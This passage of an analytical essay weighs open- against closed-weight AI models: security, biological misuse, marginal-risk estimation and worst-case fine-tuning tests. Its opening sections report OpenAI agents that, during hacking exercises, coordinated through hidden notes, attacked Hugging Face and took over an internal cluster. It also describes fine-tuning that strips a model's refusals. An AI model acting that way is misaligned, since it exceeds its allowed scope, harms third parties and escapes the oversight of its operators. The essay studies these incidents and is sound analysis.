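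*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which OpenAI published in August, gives a fuller account. The models were running as agents, each working through a long series of steps on its own. OpenAI had intended most of them to work separately, but they left notes for one another in the software-fetching program and began to share discoveries and divide up the work. Of the 898 exercises, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the exercises that the agents discussed in their notes. Most agents had already got the correct answer by cheating, but they went on attacking Hugging Face because they wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had found it. Between 13 and 19 July the agents turned back to OpenAI's own network and took over a research cluster, which finally led OpenAI's security team to them.

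OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that the agents had taken dangerous actions "that no human directed". Humans had asked the agents to hack practice targets and had removed the restraints against hacking, but they had not asked for an attack on another company. Some agents noticed the difference. A few that came across the notes declined to take part, and one described the activity as clearly unethical. Copies of the same model behaved differently, which is a reason to think of loss of control as something that has a chance of happening on each task, rather than as a fixed property of the weights.

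The test conditions were unusual, so the incident doesn't show how often a model would do this in ordinary use. Most of what is known about the causes comes from OpenAI. Two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes. Similar behaviour has occurred at other companies too. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that, to METR's knowledge, Anthropic had described similar escapes, and that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

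OpenAI's later tests show how much the holder's precautions matter. When OpenAI repeated the exercises with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT's users get, the models' tendency to attack the infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. OpenAI also ran its current monitoring system, which reads the models' written reasoning, over the records of the incident, and found that it would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This result probably overstates how well the monitor works, since OpenAI had improved it with the incident in mind. Still, a holder who uses such precautions faces much less danger than one who doesn't, even if both have good intentions.

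Publishing a model affects this danger mostly by letting more people run it on more tasks, and some of them will do no monitoring. After the break-in, OpenAI could shut down the prototype, encrypt it and restrict researchers' access to it. Nobody could do that to a model once thousands of people had copies, and OpenAI expects open-weight models to reach comparable ability soon. But closed weights did not prevent the break-in. As long as the most capable models exist first inside a few companies, the first serious loss of control will probably happen inside one of those companies.

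Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) presents the break-in as a live test of the view that open-weight models are harder to control because nobody can revoke them, but it was a poor test because the models were closed and their developer revoked the main one. The incident is better evidence against the idea that a model is safe as long as the right people hold it.

### Power in a few hands

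The break-in became public during a political argument about open weights. In mid-July Moonshot AI had unveiled Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models at a much lower price. Officials in Washington began to discuss action against Chinese models. On 24 July a group led by Nvidia and Microsoft asked policymakers to support open weights instead (Shepard, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*). Their letter mentioned neither China nor Moonshot AI.

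Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the first version of the letter, has 25 signatories, including Meta, IBM, Palantir, Mistral and Hugging Face. Google and OpenAI signed the following weekend, although both sell mostly closed models. By 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed, according to Microsoft's web page *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Anthropic did not sign. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, accused the company of using safety as an excuse to protect its business. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, replied on 27 July.

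Both sides had money at stake. Nvidia sells more chips when more people run models, and Anthropic can charge more when fewer people have an alternative. These interests are a reason to check the arguments carefully, but they don't show that either side is wrong. Scott (2026), in *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, argues that the two positions point towards the same future.

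The signatories admit that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them. They answer that closed models can fail too, in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates "single points of failure" and leaves critical technology "in the hands of a few providers". American businesses do seem to depend on very few providers. According to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026), three providers receive about 88% of the AI requests that US enterprises send from working products. The article's author works for Reflection, one of the signatories, and the figure probably leaves out models that companies run on their own machines.

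Open weights reduce this kind of dependence, since no provider can switch off a holder's copy. In 2015, Altman and Musk expressed a larger fear, that whoever held the best AI could overpower everyone else. OpenAI, which they set up to prevent this, now keeps its best models to itself. It disclosed its research prototype only after the prototype had broken into another company.

Amodei's greatest fear in the reply, which Anthropic published on its website, is also domination, but by a state. He fears that an authoritarian government could build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for permanent military superiority or very deep repression of its own people. He writes that it is irrelevant whether such a government's models have open weights, and that the most dangerous model may be one that a developer trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese army and security services.

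Misuse and loss of control are Amodei's second concern. He accepts that open-weight models may carry a higher risk of both, but he says he never wanted to ban them and considers those without dangerous abilities a public good. He argues that forbidding American companies to use Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". Such a ban would leave fewer people with access and a larger share of them hostile, but about the same number of hostile users. He would rather limit China's supply of chips, curb the copying of American models and require safety tests for all very capable models.

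Amodei is surely right about the secret model, since a rule about publication can't restrict a model that nobody publishes. His argument also slightly supports openness. If a Chinese company publishes its best model, other countries can study and use it, and the Chinese state gains no exclusive advantage from it. The state might still have a better model that it keeps secret.

The argument also applies more widely than Amodei takes it. A model far stronger than anyone else's is dangerous when held in secret, whether by a dictatorship, an elected government or a company. Courts, newspapers and elections restrain an authoritarian state less, which is a good reason to worry about it first. But if the remedy is for the United States to stay ahead, a few American companies, including Anthropic, will hold much of the resulting power, and the signatories' complaint about a few providers will apply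 again.

How far published weights could prevent domination depends on what is scarce. Bostrom illustrates this with a simple model in which building an AI takes *k* key ideas, and a researcher finds any one of them within *y* years with probability

p = 1 − e^(−ry)

where *r* is the rate at which one researcher has such ideas. For a team of *n* people who share their findings, the probability rises to

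q = 1 − e^(−rny)

If a team has probability q of finding each idea and someone working alone has probability p, the team is (q/p)^k times as likely to find all k ideas. Suppose, as an illustration, that each person has a 1% chance a year of finding a given idea, and that the team has 100 people and five years. If the AI needs one idea, the team is about 20 times as likely to succeed as someone working alone. If it needs three and none are published, the team is more than 8,000 times as likely. Secrecy therefore favours large organisations, and publishing all but the last idea gives small ones a chance.

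Bostrom adds that the result changes if computing power is scarcer than ideas. Openness then passes influence to whoever owns the most hardware, mostly those who are already rich and powerful. The world of 2026 looks more like this. Published weights let many people use AI a few months behind the best, but don't let them compete in building it. They protect a user against a provider that overcharges, spies or cuts off service, but offer much less protection against a state or company whose private model is far better than anything public.

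*Journal of Democracy*'s *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* overstates the importance of open weights when it says they are what allows activists to fight authoritarianism, since activists have other tools. But for a dissident, a model on a laptop that the authorities can neither watch nor switch off may be worth more than a better one from a company that has to obey local law.

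Restricting publication would reduce misuse and leave more power with the remaining holders. Bostrom saw one advantage in having few holders. If a future weapon is cheap to make and very hard to defend against, a handful of holders might agree not to build it, but among thousands somebody eventually would. This is a serious argument for limiting who can hold the most dangerous models, provided someone outside the group can see what the holders are doing and stop them.

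## Whether open access helps attackers or defenders more

Supporters of open weights respond to the fear of misuse by arguing that publication gives defenders the same tool as attackers. The July 2026 letter in favour of open weights applies this argument to computer security. Nvidia and the other signatories write that when attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models of comparable ability to detect and respond to threats. Dario Amodei of Anthropic replied that broad access does not necessarily help defenders more, and that the opposite seemed "at least as likely".

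For equal access to be safe, defenders must be able to act on what a model finds, their repairs must reach users quickly, and defence must take no more effort than attack. The last condition is hard to meet because an attacker needs only one way in. If a company has repaired 90% of the flaws a model can find in its systems, an attacker who uses the same model to find ten of those flaws at random has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) of finding at least one that still works. If the company has repaired 99%, the attacker's chance falls to about 10%. Real attacks often need several flaws in a row, which improves the company's odds. Even so, equal access helps a defender who repairs nearly every flaw far more than one who repairs most of them.

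### How an open model helped Hugging Face

The best-known example in favour of open access comes from the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. To find out what the intruder had done, the company had to analyse a very long log of the attack. It first tried leading closed models, which meant sending them real attack commands and malicious code. The providers' safeguards blocked these requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

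Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had published a month earlier, on its own machines. With the model's help, staff reconstructed the timeline, listed the passwords and keys the intruder had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the usual days, and no stolen credentials left the company's network. OpenAI, whose models had carried out the attack, confirmed that Hugging Face was already using open models to contain and reconstruct it when the two companies' teams made contact.

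Z.ai's lax safeguards may have helped here. The US government's testing centre, CAISI (2026), had found that GLM-5.2 would help build cyberattacks despite its safeguards, so a criminal could have benefited in the same way. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advised defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it.

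Vetted access could also have solved the problem of refusals. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, urges security teams to get approval in advance for a model OpenAI offers for investigating attacks. But a company that hasn't applied in time can't use such a scheme in an emergency, and one that has must still send its data to the provider. Open weights avoid both problems for a victim with enough hardware and skilled staff, which many lack.

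### Finding flaws and repairing them

AI could help defenders more by finding software flaws before attackers do than by investigating break-ins afterwards. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations early access to its closed model Claude Mythos Preview, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and these partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity within about a month. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 flaws in its own systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

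*China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, in eWeek, reports that when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, its own public register listed 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux kernel. Z.ai rated more than 1,000 of them high or critical. It presented the model as an "open shield", according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, and argued that small security teams and volunteer developers should have the tools that Anthropic was giving to selected partners.

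The register is weak evidence for that argument. noze found that one security company had submitted 56% of the entries and that university laboratories had supplied many of the others, so the total reflects the work of many people as well as a model. GLM-5.3's weights were also still private at the time, so the register can't show what publishing them added.

Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone repairs it. Anthropic also scans open-source software for flaws and publishes what happens to those it finds. The figures below come from Anthropic (2026) and cover November 2025 to 2 November 2026.

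| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Repaired by the maintainers | 629 |

The reported flaws include 3,225 that Anthropic sent to maintainers without an outside review. By November, maintainers had repaired about 12% of all reported flaws. In May they had repaired 75 of 530 serious flaws, or 14%, and Anthropic expected many more repairs soon because most reports were recent. Many reports were probably recent in November too, and Anthropic may miss repairs that maintainers don't announce. Still, reports have clearly been arriving faster than maintainers can deal with them. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier also noted that few flaws had been repaired, and criticised Anthropic for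 asking the public to trust data it would not release in detail.

Much open-source software depends on volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Stanley (2026), who coordinates security reports for several large projects, wrote in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that their processes were "bursting at the seams". Wider access to capable models could make this worse, because a project receives more reports when more people have the model, while the number of maintainers who can check them stays the same. This could limit the benefit that the open letter's signatories expect from having many teams find and repair flaws. Bad reports also take up time. noze cites an experiment in which AI agents produced 759 crashes in open-source programs, from which people confirmed only nine previously unknown flaws. Stanley agreed with another contributor that anyone who makes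 a flaw public should at least use AI to write a possible repair.

Organisations that own their code can repair flaws much faster. Anthropic reports that users of its Claude Security product repaired more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, partly because companies were fixing their own software. Brockman asked a publicly available OpenAI model to check his personal website, and it found 13 problems in about 15 minutes and fixed them in an hour. A simple website run by one person is an easy case, but it shows how quickly a defender can act when nobody else has to approve or install the repair.

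### Getting repairs to users

Most software runs on machines that its makers don't control, so users have to install each repair. A published repair can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw. Anyone slow to update may then be in more danger than before.

Attackers often exploit software flaws faster than users repair them. The security company Rapid7 found that 71% of exploitation starts within a week of a flaw's disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). The credit-rating company Moody's found that organisations take a median of 87 days to repair flaws that attackers are known to use (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*). If both figures describe typical organisations, attackers have more than two months to exploit a flaw in many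 of them before it is repaired.

A different measure suggests that attackers are slower. *The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old* (Heaton, 2026) studied 1,656 flaws in a US government catalogue of flaws used in real attacks. The median flaw was confirmed as used in an attack 272 days after it was published, and only 23% were confirmed within a week. These figures probably overstate how long defenders have, because the catalogue includes many old flaws and the paper appears to count to the day a flaw entered the catalogue, which may be long after the first attack. The study does show that attackers keep using flaws that users could have repaired long ago, and a model that is better at finding new flaws would not help users who don't install existing repairs.

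As of July 2026, attackers had also made little use of the flaws AI found. The security company VulnCheck found that they had exploited just 1% (Poireault, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, 2026), and a VulnCheck researcher concluded that AI was for now helping research more than attacks. By the end of September, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) had found that AI was measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation.

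This early advantage for defenders may have depended on open models being poor at building attacks. A defender can often repair a flaw once a model has found it, but an attacker must also turn it into a working attack. In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models at triggering known flaws, scoring 84.5% on CyberGym against 83.8% for Claude Mythos 5. It did much worse on ExploitBench, which tests how well models build attacks, scoring 54.4% against Mythos 5's 78.0%. A published model with those skills would suit defenders well. But GLM-5.2 had scored only 24.4% on ExploitBench two months earlier, so the weakness was disappearing fast. In October the security firm Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 had completed 3 of 13 complex simulated attacks at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out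 complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

### What defenders can do before open models catch up

Brockman published his warning shortly after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* dates it to 17 August 2026. Brockman wrote that companies had released open-weight models with cyber skills "only a few months behind the frontier", and that the next such model was likely to "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". On 27 August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Some of these companies sell the security tools they recommend, but the delay they describe agrees with independent tests.

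*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggested that the threat might not justify the alarm, citing Kimi K3's failures on browser flaws in the July government tests. K3.1 Pro's results in November made those failures less reassuring, although they came from a different kind of test.

The lag AISI measured gives defenders four to seven months to find flaws, repair them and get the repairs installed, provided they can use the closed model during that time. By convention, a person who finds a flaw gives the maintainers up to 90 days before making it public. If the maintainers take all 90 days and users take another 87 to install the repair, which is Moody's median, repair and installation take 177 days, or nearly six months. That is well over a four-month lag but about a month less than a seven-month one. If maintainers need only two weeks, Anthropic's average for serious flaws, the total falls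 to about 100 days and fits within either lag. These sums are rough, since Moody's may have started its count at a different point and half of organisations take longer than 87 days. But they suggest that faster repair and installation could matter as much as a longer lag.

In June, Anthropic predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that many other companies would have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, but less than four months later Fasano and colleagues wrote that such models had arrived. By June Anthropic had invited about 200 organisations into Project Glasswing, but it estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. The partners were well chosen, since a repair to widely used software can protect millions of people. However, most hospitals and water companies had to wait for their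 suppliers.

Brockman advises such organisations to start with the systems exposed to the internet, work through the flaws they already know about, and have AI write and test the repairs while people review the important ones. Anthropic also recommends older precautions that work even when a repair is late, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login and keeping full logs.

Whether this work gives defenders a lasting advantage depends partly on how many flaws remain. If software contained only a few flaws that a model could find, defenders could eventually remove them. But Mozilla's tenfold increase suggests that a stronger model can find many flaws its predecessor missed, so attackers and defenders may have to search again with each generation. Brockman hopes that AI will write more secure code and prove mathematically that programs behave as intended. That could favour defenders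 permanently, but mostly in new or rewritten software, while old hospital equipment would stay vulnerable for years.

### Why biology may favour the attacker

Amodei's main example against the open letter is biology, where nobody can send out a fix over the internet. He fears that a sufficiently capable model could help someone use widely available materials to turn a virus into a pandemic weapon quickly, while defence would take years even in the best case. He points to Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that accelerated Covid vaccines. Scientists published the genome of the virus in January 2020, and the United States authorised its first Covid vaccine that December, though much of the world waited longer.

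A model might speed up vaccine design, but people would still have to test the vaccine, manufacture it and give it to billions of patients. Defenders also don't know which virus an attacker will choose. Better ventilation, stockpiled masks and early detection would help against many diseases, but they depend far more on money and construction than on public access to a model. Biology therefore seems to meet none of the three conditions for equal access to be safe.

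The letter's argument about defenders concerns cybersecurity and does not address biology. Scott Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, gives some reasons to worry less about bioterrorism, though he is not replying to Amodei. Most bioterrorists have been very bad at it, and the median number of deaths in the non-state attacks on Wikipedia's list is zero. The classic agents, such as anthrax and ricin, also don't scale to mass killing.

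This record is only moderately reassuring. Amodei is worried about viruses that spread from person to person, and we can learn little from a median about a rare attack that could kill millions. The attackers on the list also lacked today's AI. A capable model could change the outcome if they failed mainly because they didn't know what to do, but its advice would help less if they lacked materials or practical laboratory skill. Amodei says only that models "may be able" to help in this way, and wants developers to test for it before release.

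Restrictions on models can hinder legitimate researchers in biology too, as they did Hugging Face. Alexander says Claude Fable readily stopped answering when asked about biology, although Anthropic has since improved this a little. But biological defence depends on a limited number of laboratories, manufacturers and health agencies, while almost every organisation has computers to protect. Vetted access could probably reach most of the biologists who need a dangerous ability, so the case for publishing that ability is much weaker than in computer security.

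### Waiting for a small disaster

Alexander is willing to wait because he expects small disasters to come first and provoke governments into acting. He bases this on September 11, Covid and the Hugging Face break-in, and thinks that even an AI-assisted anthrax attack that killed two people instead of one would make the government "ban everything".

His strongest objection to his own argument is that there may be no attempt in the interval before AI makes attacks far deadlier. If attempts occur independently at an average rate of *r* a year, and that interval lasts *t* years, the probability of no warning is

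p = e^(−rt)

With one attempt every two years and an interval of one year, the probability of no warning is 61%. Alexander replies that AI would probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier. If AI raised the rate to two a year, the probability would fall to 14%. These rates are invented, but they show how much his argument depends on attackers attempting attacks more often soon enough. He adds that hacking alone would probably alarm governments in time.

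For an incident to serve as a warning about AI, people also have to know that AI was involved. After the July break-in, the public learned which models were responsible only because OpenAI disclosed it. If a criminal runs an open-weight model on a private machine, no developer has a record of the requests. Investigators might never learn that AI had helped with a small anthrax attack, and the attack would then give the government no reason to restrict AI.

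A disaster also might not prompt the right response. Alexander counts the break-in as a case where disaster changes politics, yet within about a week of its disclosure a group of large technology companies was campaigning for open weights. That is a reasonable reaction to an attack by closed models, but it shows that people can draw different lessons from the same disaster. Hacking at least offers many chances to learn from limited damage. The first successful attack with a contagious virus might already be the large disaster, so relying on an earlier warning is much riskier in that case.

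## How to measure the danger that a release adds

People who mean harm already have search engines, hacking tools and the models that other developers have published. They would do some of their damage whether or not a new model came out. To estimate what a release adds, one has to subtract that damage:

marginal risk = expected harm if the developer publishes − expected harm if it does not

"Marginal" means additional here, so a marginal risk can be large. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed six steps for estimating marginal risk. They also checked seven earlier studies against these steps, each on a different kind of misuse, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons or voice-cloning scams, and found six incomplete. An incomplete study may still be right about the danger, but it doesn't show that open models add to it.

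### The six steps, with one example

Kapoor and colleagues analyzed fake sexual images of real people as one example. They first defined the threat by identifying who would do what, and with what resources. In this case, individuals, or groups on sites such as Reddit and Telegram, alter pictures of public figures or people they know without their consent.

The second step is to examine the risk that existed before open models. People had long made such images with Photoshop, and a Telegram bot that used older techniques had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. The third step is to examine existing defences. The software already ran on ordinary computers, so nobody could do much about its spread, but social media platforms could take the images down, and the nonprofit Stop NCII coordinated removals across several of them.

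The next step in the framework is to look for evidence of added risk. Users could fine-tune an open image generator to depict a particular person, and once somebody shared the fine-tuned model, others could make such images with far less skill than Photoshop requires. The developer of a closed generator could block such requests, but users of an open one could easily get around any block. By early 2024, several incidents had done clear harm.

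The fifth step is to assess how easily society could defend itself against the new risk. Some of these generators ran on a phone, so it was too late to stop them spreading. Websites and police could still act against the images and against versions tuned to make them. The last step is to state the uncertainties and assumptions. Better safeguards in future models would not affect the ones already in circulation, and offenders might move to anonymous or encrypted services. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added considerable risk and that defence looked hard.

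Kapoor and colleagues reached the opposite result for automated searches for software flaws. Attackers already had good tools for this, defenders could use the same models, and they knew of no attacker who had succeeded with an open model. They therefore judged the added risk low, assuming that defenders would keep better access and that stronger models would not greatly change the balance. By autumn 2026, open-weight models could build complete attacks. Anyone who cites the 2024 result therefore has to redo the last three steps.

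The image generators of 2024 were weak by today's standards but still added a serious risk, because they let unskilled people do something new and there were few defences against it. A model's general ability is therefore a poor guide to its marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the framework covers only deliberate misuse, can't deal with dangers nobody has thought of, and offers no way to weigh the added risk against the benefits of publishing.

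### What to compare a release with

The result of the fourth step depends heavily on the comparison. Suppose, as an invented example, that 10% of the novices who attempt some dangerous task would succeed with the help of a new open-weight model.

| What novices would use otherwise | Success without the new model | Added by the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Books and advice, no AI or internet | 1% | 9 points |
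| A search engine | 2% | 8 points |
| The best closed model, with its filters on | 4% | 6 points |
| The best open-weight model already out | 9% | 1 point |

A critic who says that the model makes novices ten times as likely to succeed and a developer who says that it adds one percentage point can both be right. Company policies allow either comparison. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) quotes Amazon's safety policy, which gives internet search as an example of the existing tools used for comparison, and Microsoft's, which also counts open-weight models already available. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers do not consistently specify which comparison they use.

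The comparison with a closed model is the hardest to make, because it depends on how often attackers get past the closed model's filters. If they nearly always do, a closed model helps them almost as much as an open one. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed model is safe and recommend examining how well its defences work.

The right comparison for a developer deciding whether to publish a model is with what people would have without it. That usually includes the best open-weight model already available. It may also include a rival's model due next month, in which case withholding this one would delay attackers by only a month. In the summer of 2026, a new leading open-weight model appeared roughly every six weeks, so one developer's restraint might not have delayed attackers for long.

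The delay also differs from one group to another. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, treats the wait for an adequate substitute as random. If the members of a group find substitutes at an average rate of λ a year, the share who still have none after *t* years is

e^(−λt)

Publication adds only to the abilities of people who would not otherwise have access to the model. Commey's illustrative yearly rates of gaining access by other routes are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers, who can steal weights or buy access through intermediaries, and 0.70 for ordinary defenders. At these rates, publication would still add to the abilities of 39% of the sophisticated attackers and 50% of the defenders after one year. Casual attackers have few other routes, so it would add to the abilities of nearly all of them.

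Supporters of open weights can point to the defenders in this calculation, and opponents can point to the casual attackers. Which group matters more depends on how much damage a casual attacker could do with the AI model, and for biological weapons that could be a great deal. Commey compares four policies, from controlled access to release with minimal restrictions. Each comes out best under some assumptions, and Commey does not claim that the calculation settles the question.

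### How small increases add up

A rule that compares each release with the best open-weight model already out can let danger build up over many releases, because every model that passes becomes the comparison for the next. Suppose the rule allows any release that adds no more than one percentage point to the novices' chance of success. In the example above, twenty more releases could raise the chance from 10% to 30% without any of them breaking the rule. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also warns that small increases in marginal risk can add up to a substantial increase in overall risk.

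Competition can make this worse. According to Williams and colleagues, at least six of the thirteen organisations that had published safety policies by October 2025 referred to risk relative to their competitors' models. OpenAI's policy, for example, allowed it to relax a safeguard if a rival released an equally dangerous model without one, as long as doing so did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Under such policies, the least careful developer can set the standard for the rest. Williams and colleagues point out that a regulator would not relax an airline's safety rules because more passengers had died on a competitor's flights.

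Comparing a new system with existing ones is a sensible test when the existing ones are acceptably safe. European transport regulators, for example, require a new system to be at least as safe as current ones. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts the stable baselines in older safety-critical industries with the shifting baselines in AI, which can hide a rise in the total danger.

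Some critics reject the idea of marginal risk. The blog post *Marginal risk is BS* calls it "yet another excuse to keep building dangerous AI systems" and gives the example of a badly secured virus laboratory with a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. Adding a second, equally careless laboratory would nearly double the danger.

The comparison fits loss of control better than misuse. Williams and colleagues note that if each of two models has a 1% chance of escaping its holder's control, running both makes an escape almost twice as likely. Two models that could help the same criminal are closer to substitutes, because someone who already has one may gain little from the other.

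The best reply to the objection about small increases is that withholding a model prevents only the harm that people could not do without it. If attackers already have an equivalent model, keeping a second one private denies legitimate users its benefits and protects almost nobody, even if publishing the first was a mistake.

The reply works only if the models are interchangeable. Williams and colleagues say this requires that attackers know about the other model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely. A near-copy of a published model may come close to meeting all three, but a slightly better model does not.

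A developer can guard against gradual increases in danger by comparing each new model with two baselines. Comparing it with the best open-weight model already released shows whether withholding it would prevent anything. Comparing it with a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2023, shows how far the total danger has risen. The developer can set a ceiling on that total and withhold any model that would exceed it, even if the model is only slightly more dangerous than those already released. The ceiling can't undo earlier releases, and it won't limit the total danger unless other developers follow it too.

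The total is also very hard to estimate. The online essay *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* estimates that publishing models able to help amateurs significantly with biological weapons would kill around 100,000 people a year in expectation, mostly through a small added chance of a pandemic like Covid. The essay puts Covid's toll at about 30 million and the added chance at somewhat more than 0.1% a year. Multiplying 30 million by 0.1% gives 30,000, so reaching 100,000 requires a chance well above 0.1%, deadlier pandemics, or both.

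The essay compares a world with dangerous open models to one in which none are open and closed models have good safeguards. If attackers could use any of these models equally well, publishing the first would add nearly all the expected deaths, and publishing the second would add very few. A developer therefore needs to be most careful when its model would be the first open one to reach a dangerous level.

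### Testing the model an attacker could make

Counting how often an open-weight model refuses harmful requests tests only the version that the developer releases, as Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, a study from OpenAI. Developers used to estimate a model's danger this way, but attackers can remove the refusals and train the model further in the skills they want. According to Casper and colleagues, developers and hobbyists have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards.

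*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the developer of an open-weight model should also set its warning levels lower, because it will have few ways to intervene later. Z.ai co-wrote the framework.

OpenAI did its study before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They first trained the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, to stop refusing, after which it complied with almost every unsafe request. They then trained it to do as well as possible at biology with a web browser, and at hacking exercises with a command line. OpenAI did not release these altered versions.

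Wallace and colleagues compared the biology version with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that did not refuse. One test consisted of long written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the biology version beat the experts' score of about 20%. A developer that tested only the released version would have concluded that the model had no useful knowledge.

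The altered model did less well on the other biology tests. It scored one point higher than o3 on a test of practical laboratory knowledge but lower on all the rest, and it was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. It was generally the strongest of the open-weight models. On four additional tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

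Training hardly improved gpt-oss at hacking. The trained model scored slightly higher on a set of professional-level puzzles, but the difference was within the margin of error, and its score stayed below o3's. None of the models completed any of five simulated networks without hints. They mismanaged their time, misused their tools and abandoned promising approaches, and training on hacking did little to correct these general faults. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each puzzle to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching for flaws in a private copy of some software could make that many attempts, but making them on a live system would probably attract attention.

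Before it published the model, OpenAI asked two questions, according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The first was whether attackers could train the model to reach the level that OpenAI's safety policy calls High, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that they could not. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models can do in biology. Another open-weight model already scored about as well on most of the tests. Wallace and colleagues judged that the release added little risk, and their results contributed to the decision to publish.

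The study's main comparison was strict in one respect, because Wallace and colleagues gave the other open-weight models neither the extra training nor the same tools, and so probably overstated gpt-oss's lead. The comparison with o3 was more lenient, because it assumed that attackers could use all of a closed model's abilities, as if it never refused. The tests were harmless stand-ins for dangerous work, and OpenAI chose most of them.

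A model can also be highly capable with only a small lead over other models. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that the best models, open and closed, came within five points of the expert score on the laboratory-knowledge test. Wallace and colleagues themselves warned that a series of open releases could reach a dangerous level even if no single release made a clear jump.

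In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object that OpenAI compared its model with a baseline that keeps changing, used its own standards and had no outside oversight. They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba published similar models within weeks without presenting comparable tests. Still, OpenAI's method was much better than counting refusals. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that any worst-case assessment of an open-weight model must consider malicious fine-tuning, but that nobody yet knows how to estimate the worst case rigorously.

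### What government testers found

CAISI instead downloaded GLM-5.2's weights, ran them on servers it rented and finished its assessment on 8 July 2026, about three weeks after the release. The scores below are percentages from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). ExploitBench gives a model credit for each stage of an attack that it reaches.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
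|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building attacks on known flaws (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

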